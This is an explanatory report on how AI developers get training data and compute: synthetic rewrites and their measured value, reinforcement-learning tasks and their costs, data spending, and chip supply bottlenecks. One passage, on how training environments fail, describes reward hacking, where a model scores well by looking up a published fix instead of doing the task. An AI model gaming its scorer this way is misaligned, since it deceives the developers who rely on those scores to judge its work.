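Real models probably lose rare cases faster, because they tend to favour likely wording and make mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. Rare cases disappeared first, and the output then drifted away from the original text.

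Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage came from discarding the human data. When they kept that data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, the loss stopped rising from one generation to the next. In the example above, the document about the rare disease would stay in the collection, although it could become a smaller share.

Pretraining in practice is much closer to the second setting, since developers keep their human text and mix synthetic data into it. The synthetic data may still do harm. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model trained on children's stories got worse when as little as 1% of its data was synthetic. In their own experiments, with more than 1,000 models, textbook-style text often caused such damage, especially with small datasets, but rephrased text did not. They tested only one generation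 of synthetic data, so their results don't show what happens when each new model learns from text written by the last.

### AI-written pages on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to. Bestvater and colleagues found significant signs of AI writing or editing on more than a third of the English pages published since ChatGPT's release. Old crawls preserve the earlier web, so here too the synthetic text adds to human text rather than replacing it. But here developers don't choose the AI-written text or know exactly which pages contain it.

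One precaution against model-written text is to use only old pages. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) restricted their human text to pages archived before 2023, but they did not measure how much harm the later pages would have done. The precaution has a serious drawback for a commercial model, because it also removes everything people have written about events since then.

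### Which rewrites help

Kang and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Large training runs reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster on a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds Common Crawl than on Common Crawl alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than Common Crawl. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A leading developer would probably gain less, because the Common Crawl text was unfiltered and rephrasing also cleans it up.

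In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared instructions for having a model rewrite text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their results on 12 tests. The training data was usually half rewritten text and half human text from high-scoring FineWeb pages.

| Training text | Average score |
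|---|---|
| High-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM only | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Changing the structure of a document helped more than changing its wording. Some of the gain may come from the tests themselves, which include mathematics problems and questions about tables.

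Larger rewriting models did not help much. The score was 15.31 with a rewriter of 1 billion parameters and 14.76 with one of 27 billion. Kang and colleagues also found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further gain. Rewriting may still depend on distillation, because even a small rewriter can have learned far more than the model it helps to train. Niklaus and colleagues got a higher score, 15.88, with rewrites by SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as the models in the test.

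A good recipe still helps in somewhat larger models. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had average scores 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher when trained with its synthetic data than with an earlier synthetic dataset, Nemotron-Synth. Because both datasets are synthetic, the comparison doesn't show how much human text either could replace.

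### What a rewritten token is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured an exchange rate. They added synthetic tokens, S, to the usual loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × S)^β.

Here η is the value of a synthetic token as a fraction of a fresh human one. It falls as the developer adds more synthetic text per human token, r = S/D:

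η = (R\*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R\*)).

As in the formula for repeated text, R\* is a ceiling. Paraphrases of a dataset can never be worth more than R\* times the dataset itself. But R\* is no longer a constant. For paraphrases by SmolLM2-1.7B, the fit was

ln R\* = 30.50 − 1.52 × ln(D/N) − 1.30 × ln N,

so paraphrases lose value as the model grows and as human text becomes more plentiful. The table applies the fit to models with 20 human tokens per parameter.

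| Parameters | Most that paraphrases can add, as a multiple of the human text | Paraphrased tokens that replace one fresh token, at 50% of the mixture | The same, at 80% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 35 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 million | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 600 million | 0.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03 | about 35 | about 140 |

Qin and colleagues did not count the compute used to write the paraphrases. Roberts and colleagues estimate it at 4 FLOP per rewriter parameter per token written, 2 for reading the source and 2 for writing, assuming that a rewrite is as long as its source. But in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the source documents 1,243. With those lengths, the estimate would be about 5.5 FLOP.

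Even at 4 FLOP per parameter, SmolLM2-1.7B uses nearly twice as much compute to write a token as a 600-million-parameter model uses to train on it. At a 50% share, replacing one fresh token would take about five times as much compute as training on it. The compute used for writing matters much less when the model being trained is larger.

The last row of the table matters most to leading developers, but it rests on models less than a tenth the size of theirs. Roberts and colleagues dispute its result. They trained four 22-billion-parameter models on 76 billion tokens each, varying only the share of rewritten text. They measured bits per byte, a form of loss (lower is better) that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

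| Share rewritten | Average of 16 sources | English web pages (C4) | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.827 | 1.106 |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.828 | 0.694 |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.680 |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.874 | 0.698 |

At a share of 32%, the rewritten tokens were worth about as much as fresh ones for predicting ordinary web pages. The formula Qin and colleagues fitted implies they would be worth only about a third as much. The extrapolation to large models therefore looks too pessimistic, although the two teams used different text and tests.

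The improvement in the average is less impressive than it looks, because a third of it comes from programming languages. The human text was educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, while SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code, so the new model was learning about code from SmolLM2's rewrites, a form of distillation. When the human text came from DCLM, a stronger source, the best share of rewritten text fell to about 10% and the gain was much smaller.

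The best share also depends on compute. Roberts and colleagues estimated that, for the average of the 16 sources, it rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 FLOP, partly because writing the text comes to take little compute compared with training.

### When the human text is fixed

Those runs had unlimited human text. Roberts and colleagues also tested the case most relevant to scarcity, with only 5 billion human tokens and no strong model to do most of the teaching. For each model size, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens. They then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, GLM-5.2.

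Models trained only on human text got worse when the compute budget exceeded three passes over the data. Models trained on a mix of human text and model-written rewrites beat the best human-only run at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with a budget of three passes to 71% with a budget of 24. At 71%, generating the rewrites takes about a third of the total compute, because the rewriter is as large as the model being trained.

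This is good evidence that a model can gain from rewrites even when the rewriter can add few facts to the original text. In that case, the gain must come mostly from presenting the same facts in new ways.

Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, trains the rewriter to produce text that the main model still needs. The main model first trains until it stops improving. The rewriter is then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful to the main model at that point. It rewrites the whole dataset again, and the cycle repeats, usually three times. Yu and Xiong gave each model a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text and estimated how many distinct human tokens would have produced the same test results.

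| Parameters | Human tokens available | Worth with repetition | Worth with SynPro | SynPro compared with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 times |

For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, training the rewriter and writing the text took 118 of the 614 H100 chip-hours. When the researchers used an earlier version of the 400-million-parameter model as its own rewriter, the gain fell only from 5.2 times to 4.8 times, although outside models still scored the rewrites.

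These multiples come from nine multiple-choice tests and overstate the method's benefit. The 1.1-billion-parameter model processed 56.8 billion tokens, most of them repeated or synthetic, and supposedly did as well as with 57.4 billion distinct human-written tokens. It beat a model trained on fresh text at answering common-sense questions (46% against 41%) but did worse at choosing how a passage continues (49% against 53%). Rewriting text as questions and answers is probably better at preparing a model for such questions than at replacing ordinary prose.

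### Use in released models

Developers of open models already use synthetic data on a large scale. It makes up nearly half of K2-Horizon's shared pretraining corpus. Niklaus and colleagues report that the makers of Nemotron-CC, an open dataset, rephrased 2 trillion tokens, and that several recent language models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion synthetic tokens.

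Microsoft's Phi models relied on textbook-style text. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argued that such text improves reasoning, but acknowledged that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent things.

None of this shows that synthetic data can replace most of the human text used to train a leading model. The models that wrote K2-Horizon's synthetic text had been trained on human writing.

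### What compute can and can't replace

Synthetic data turns part of a text shortage into a demand for compute. Most of that compute goes to training on the extra text rather than writing it, if a small model can rewrite text well enough. Rewriting 100 trillion tokens once with a model the size of SmolLM2 would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.14% of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Using a rewriting model as large as the model being trained would add two-thirds to the compute needed to train on each rewritten token.

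But even if SynPro's smallest gain over repetition, 3.4 times, held for leading models, it would cover only about a year and a half of growth in demand for text. The gain fell as the models grew, and the largest experiment used only 4 billion tokens of human-written text.

The benefit of rewriting also depends on the kind of knowledge. In the 22-billion-parameter runs by Roberts and colleagues, replacing half the human text with rewrites cut the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.825 to 0.450 bits per byte, but raised it from 2.794 to 3.140 on university-level questions about theorems. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed (44.9% with human text alone and 44.4% with rewrites). Rewriting seems to help most with skills that a model can practise in many forms, and less with facts.

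Rewrites can introduce false facts. Yu and Xiong found that their rewriter produced a relevant question with a correct answer 35% of the time before special training and 96% after. In one FinePhrase document, African leaders created a development programme in 1999, a date that doesn't appear in the source. Measuring loss on other text will rarely reveal an error like that.

Developers can use software to filter out many wrong answers in mathematics and programming, but they have no such check for most facts about the world. Rewriting also cannot supply facts that are in neither the source text nor the rewriter's training data. Information about recent events, unpublished measurements and unwritten practical knowledge still has to come from people or instruments. So does much everyday usage in languages with little digital text. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary Danish and Turkish words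 caused high losses when they were rare in the training data, and a model that has seldom seen such words is unlikely to use them well.

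## Tasks and feedback for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses little text, but it needs tasks that a model can attempt and a reliable way to score each attempt. Developers can't download these in bulk as they did web pages. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its leading models improved only through training after pretraining. A developer in that position is more likely to run short of good tasks than of web text.

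### One training step on a coding task

Suppose an online shop's software charges sales tax twice when a customer uses a discount code. The task consists of the shop's code from before a programmer fixed the bug, a short description of the problem, and a set of automated tests, at least one of which fails. The training environment also includes a sealed-off computer where the model can read files, edit code and run programs.

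The model attempts the task many times, say 64. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. In one it may find the line that adds the tax a second time, and in another it may edit the wrong file. The scorer then runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a 1 if the failing tests now pass and the others still do, and a 0 otherwise.

If 4 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.0625. In a common method called GRPO, the training program subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives 3.9 for a success and −0.26 for a failure. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

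Generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model require only chips. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites a study in which generating attempts took more than 70% of the time. People have to supply the code, the description, the tests and a working sandbox, although in this example a programmer had already done most of that while fixing the bug.

### Where the tasks come from

Public code archives hold many such fixes. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, began as 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. Its developers dropped changes that lacked a clear description or a test, and had a language model write installation instructions for the rest. Software then ran the tests before and after each fix to confirm that the fix made the failing tests pass and broke nothing else. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the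 original changes. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

Most other occupations have no public archive of problems with tested solutions, so vendors build the tasks. According to ChinaTalk, a vendor building slide-making tasks might clone PowerPoint and hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the slides. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI, give the example of a cloned Bloomberg terminal. The model must find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and the scorer compares its answers with the correct figures. Such a clone can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

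### How training environments fail

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix an old bug may look up the published solution or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Training on that score then makes this kind of cheating more likely. One founder said preventing it takes many rounds of checking. Tests can also pass code that works but is badly designed.

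Tasks can also be too hard or too easy. If all 64 attempts at a task get the same score, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The table gives the chance of this happening for different success rates.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all 64 get the same score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 50% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 53% |

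This fits the advice of several interviewees, who wanted the model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, sometimes before anyone has used them. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes how the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

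The coverage of a set of tasks is harder to judge than its difficulty. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors sell hastily built website clones that are too buggy to use for training. Even a good set of tasks may teach a narrow skill. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to produce but improve other abilities less.

Poor working conditions probably make these problems worse. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said her client sharply cut the time allowed per task while the project's workforce tripled. She was not paid for tasks that ran over. Contractors under that pressure have a reason to let a language model do the work, which quality control is meant to catch.

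### What a task costs

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Clone of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed clone of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Vendor contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Most of these figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews. Kourabi and Patel report the $20,000 price for website clones and say that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

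Expert time accounts for much of the price of a task. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade tasks, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Their pay averages $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. If two-thirds of a task's price goes to experts at that rate, a price of $200 to $2,000 covers roughly 1 to 12 hours of work.

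The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that each attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens and that a laboratory could otherwise sell that capacity for $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts, one use of the task costs

500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480,

and five uses cost $2,400. They concluded that a laboratory shouldn't spend only $100 on a task that will consume so much compute, and predicted prices of a few thousand dollars within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully built tasks, so it would benefit if laboratories agreed. The prices Barber and Denain later reported were mostly lower.

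The $2,400 is also a selling price, which can be far above the cost of the chips. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that ratio, the compute would cost about $350. The $2,400 figure is right only for a laboratory that has to turn away paying customers to train.

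### Spending on data and on compute

Few companies publish what they spend on data, so the comparison combines company accounts with press reports. The estimate of total vendor sales comes from *A Stargate for Data* (2026), by Will Depue of OpenAI, and excludes what laboratories spend on their own data teams.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by all data vendors | about $7 billion | per year, 2026 |
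| Mercor's revenue | $614 million | first half of 2026 |
| Training environments, as discussed at Anthropic | over $1 billion | year from September 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.9 billion | first half of 2026 |
| OpenAI's R&D, all costs | $19.2 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, projected | about $19 billion | 2026 |

Half of the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on training environments would be about 8% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026. The ratio is rough because the company may have spent more or less than it discussed, and it also buys other data. The compute figure includes Anthropic's everyday use of its own models as well as research.

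TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's 2025 R&D total went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for compute. The other $8.6 billion has to cover researchers' pay and other suppliers as well as data, so it is only a loose upper limit on data spending.

The vendors' total sales give a better upper limit on what OpenAI and Anthropic paid them. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute and Anthropic's, at its first-half pace, come to about $31 billion a year. Even if the two companies had bought everything the vendors sold, they would have spent less than a quarter as much on it as on R&D compute.

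Chinese laboratories also buy from US data vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. That sum covers many kinds of data, and the share spent on training environments is unknown.

### Why low spending is hard to interpret

Laboratories' low spending on data suggests that they already have enough, provided they can turn extra money into good data fairly quickly. If they can, and more data would raise capability more cheaply than more compute, they should be moving money into data until the advantage disappears.

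Barber and Denain report that the main operational bottleneck is producing more reinforcement learning tasks while maintaining their quality. One founder said this was the only thing keeping the company's revenue from growing faster. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as his company can supply, although he has an interest in describing demand as strong.

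A general shortage of experts is an unlikely explanation. Two-thirds of a $1 billion budget would pay experts at $111 an hour for 6 million hours of work, or about 3,000 people working full time. Mercor says it has more than 100,000 experts in its network. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Laboratories can train more managers and reviewers, so this shortage should ease with time, but not soon enough for a model due next quarter.

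The evidence of a compute shortage is more direct. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the third quarter of 2026, the company blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute, according to Sacra. Paying extra to get chips sooner shows that Anthropic needs them. But some of those chips serve customers, so the purchase doesn't show that a shortage of compute limits the company's research more than a shortage of tasks does.

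The premium for exclusive tasks is weaker evidence of scarcity, because a laboratory may pay four or five times as much to keep a task from its competitors even if vendors could easily make more. The best test would be to spend the same extra amount on tasks in one training run and on compute in another, then compare the resulting models. Without such tests, the spending figures are compatible with a severe shortage of good tasks in some fields and an ample supply in others.

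### Whether more training helps, and with what

Epoch AI notes in a discussion of the cost of running models that there is little public evidence on how capability grows with more reinforcement learning. If a model can already solve a task some of the time, letting it work longer on each answer often seems more efficient than training it further. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before, however long it worked.

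Laboratories have used very different amounts of compute for training after pretraining. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google probably used less than 5% as much compute for this later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining, and they put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. OpenAI's 18 months of progress on one pretrained model suggests that doing much more later training can improve models, but the company increased its compute and its stock of tasks together, so we can't separate their effects from this evidence.

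The evidence from recent open models is also mixed. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4 gained most from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. According to Dataconomy, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who invested in the training-environment company Prime Intellect, has said he is optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning itself. Environments could remain valuable even if he is right, because developers also use successful attempts as examples for supervised training.

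The case for collecting fewer tasks depends on transfer, meaning improvement on work that the model did not train on. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that reasoning models had improved most in fields with checkable answers and had struggled elsewhere. It also described OpenAI's o3 working out where a photograph was taken, which OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do. This is transfer, but to another task with a checkable answer, so it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks makes a model better at work such as legal advice or design.

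Scores on office work have risen since then. In GDPval, a test by OpenAI, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks such as preparing a tax return. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the human's about 71% of the time. The gains could be transfer from coding and mathematics, but OpenAI also buys tasks written by professionals in many fields, and training on those could explain them too. Researchers could test for transfer more clearly by training a model only on checkable tasks and measuring how much its other work improved.

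### Tasks written by models

A model that could write its own tasks would relieve the shortage of human task-writers. In programming, this already works in a limited way. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method that takes working software and has a language model introduce subtle errors or reverse earlier fixes. The method can also use simple rules to delete a loop or swap the two branches of a condition. A new bug becomes a task only if it breaks at least one existing test, so the method still needs software and tests written by people. Even then, fixing the bug may not teach a model anything new.

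Models are also starting to write rubrics, though in early 2026 laboratories still relied mainly on people for this. ChinaTalk notes that asking GPT-6 Astra to build a slide-making environment may eventually work as well for a developer as buying one. Vendors already use models heavily. According to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Mercor says it spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, though that comparison probably leaves out its contractors.

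Human work will be hardest to replace on the tasks that are hardest to score. A test suite can reject a faulty programming task, but if one model writes a legal problem, the answer and the rubric, all three can contain the same mistake.

### Usage logs, expert demonstrations and company records

Some useful feedback comes from people doing their ordinary work. When a programmer keeps or deletes a model's edit, the log records a rough judgement of the edit's quality at almost no extra cost. Kourabi and Patel credit carefully selected user data with helping the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models on far smaller budgets than those of the leading laboratories. Google has records of how hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and other products, but internal politics and technical obstacles may delay their use in training. Logs are also an imperfect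 measure of quality because users sometimes accept wrong answers.

Experts can record complete solutions with explanations. A developer can train on a good demonstration without building an automatic scorer, so demonstrations are useful in fields where results are hard to check. Vendors collect many demonstrations, and OpenAI processes contractors' work on an internal platform called Feather.

Other employers hold records of real work that never reached the web. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend large sums on companies' private code, including bugs and the engineers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups for their code. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* points out that healthcare records are divided among hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients. It estimates that AI developers have used less than 0.01% of all data. That figure is a poor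 measure of how much useful training material remains, since a sensor log and a surgeon's notes can take up the same storage space.

Trask and Strahm argue in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that paid experts and user feedback bring only small improvements at high cost, and that opening up private data would bring much larger gains. OpenAI's progress through later training is evidence against their view of experts and feedback. Their claim about private data is hard to test while most of that data stays private.

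### Depue's case for a data megaproject

Depue argues that developers already have methods that could automate most office work but lack data on how people do it. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if they had equally broad training data in those fields. The speed of automation would then depend on how quickly developers could collect records of procedures, exceptions and unwritten know-how.

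He expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to double every year for four years to reach that from today's $7 billion. His proposals include surveying what data is missing, licensing private collections, buying companies for their records, and persuading firms to stop deleting documents that might later be useful.

One argument for such high spending is that a system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to finish it, so a dataset that teaches it the last 1% could be worth far more than its effect on a test score suggests. The argument is strongest for jobs where one failed step ruins the result. In many other jobs, an employer can benefit from a system that does most of the work.

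Depue also reasons that data and compute are equally important, so laboratories should come to spend similar amounts on them. But equal importance doesn't imply equal spending. A car needs both an engine and tyres, but tyres cost much less. Spending on data would approach spending on compute only if each extra dollar of data kept producing large gains, and nobody has measured this at the scale he proposes.

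A difference in feedback also weakens his comparison with programming. Programmers left a huge public record, and they wrote tests that can score a new solution in seconds. Accountants' files could supply a similar record, but an expert would still need to judge much of the work. With more data alone, AI might therefore remain worse at accounting than at programming.

The companies with the most valuable records also have reasons not to share them. A reader replied to Depue that firms will not want a laboratory to learn the skills that set them apart from competitors. The reader suggested instead a model that learns on the job from a company's data and keeps what it learns inside that company. Such a model would still need access to the records, but the laboratory that built it would not have to collect them.

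## Compute and the chip supply chain

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users all compete for the same chips. An AI chip passes through several factories before it reaches a data centre, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Packaging was the slowest stage in late 2024 and memory in 2025. By late 2026, advanced logic was in short supply too.

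### From wafer to data centre

Production starts with a disc of silicon called a wafer. A factory etches circuits into it and cuts it into logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that holds a model's parameters while the chip works. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all the logic dies, then mounts dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called packaging, and TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. After testing, suppliers assemble the chips into racks of servers, which a cloud company installs in a data centre.

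Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Installation then took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An extra order of wafers therefore takes more than four months to become working compute, even if every factory has spare capacity.

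Expanding the factories takes longer. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), and the sources discussed below.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How fast supply can grow | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, using lithography machines from ASML | Years for a new factory; up to 8 months for equipment | Short |
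| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Shortage likely to last through 2027 | Suppliers effectively sold out as of May |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel as an alternative | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | Short |
| Testing and assembly | TSMC and outside contractors | Up to 8 months for equipment | Newer chips take much longer to test |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and AI developers | Under 6 months to double one site, in a fast case | Depends on power connections |
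| Finance | Company earnings, lenders, shareholders | Weeks or months for a bond or share sale | Spending is overtaking cash flow |

### Logic wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, but AI has used only a small part of them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, compared with more than 90% of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the remaining logic production went into phones, computers and network equipment. A designer that needed more logic dies could outbid a phone maker, but it couldn't do the same for packaging or HBM because AI chips were already taking nearly all of the supply.

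This advantage is shrinking. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's most advanced capacity. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between demand and capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*, 2026). TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it is also reportedly planning to raise advanced wafer prices by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation could pay up to 25% more.

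TSMC has kept its investment budget for 2026 at $60–64 billion, even though in October it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). One possible reason is that it can't get equipment any faster. Tom's Hardware reports that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, while delivery times, previously three to six months, had stretched to as long as eight. TSMC may also be wary of building factories it wouldn't need if demand for AI fell.

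### Packaging and testing

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and press reports. Epoch AI collected the figures for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, the lower and upper figures come from Tom's Hardware and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026), which cite different industry estimates.

| Year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
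|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 |

Even this growth hasn't ended the shortage. The packaging shortage eased during 2025, but in July 2026 Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). The same month, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders spilling over to other chip factories and to outside packaging and testing companies. By October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices by 10% to 20%.

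A 20% rise in the price of packaging would do little to reduce demand, because packaging makes up only about 15% of the cost of an AI chip's components and the rise would add about 3% to that cost. Buyers will pay it, so TSMC will still have to decide who gets the capacity.

Testing could become the next obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests mean each machine handles fewer chips a day, so output can stall even when dies, memory and packaging are available.

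Other suppliers will take time to help. Intel is preparing to expand a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, for customers' 2027 products. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the silicon wiring layers for CoWoS in the United States, but expects to increase production only in the first half of 2028. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, Wei hinted in October that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and couldn't get enough capacity there. This may mean TSMC expects the shortage to ease, since it would need spare capacity to help them.

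### The memory shortage

Memory is the largest component cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The later share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the extreme that moved the share furthest in that direction. Four US chip designers increased their total spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

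The main reason is that each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Chips with faster arithmetic but no faster memory would be idle for much of that time.

Micron's executive vice president said in December 2025 that the gap between memory supply and demand was the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including ASML's lithography machines. These offers are more convincing evidence of a shortage, since customers would be unlikely to make them if they could get enough memory through ordinary orders.

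The three HBM makers also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so AI demand raised prices in those industries too. In June 2026, US trade associations for telecoms companies, carmakers, medical device makers and others asked the Trump administration to deal with the emerging memory shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. If memory makers move production from ordinary memory to HBM, AI developers get more supply and these other industries get less.

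### Data centres

Construction at the largest sites has kept up with the supply of chips so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1, a site in Tennessee built by xAI (now SpaceXAI), grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025. A company that already has a building and a power connection can evidently add chips in months. These record sites are weaker evidence about ordinary projects, which may wait much longer for electricity.

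### New sales and the installed stock

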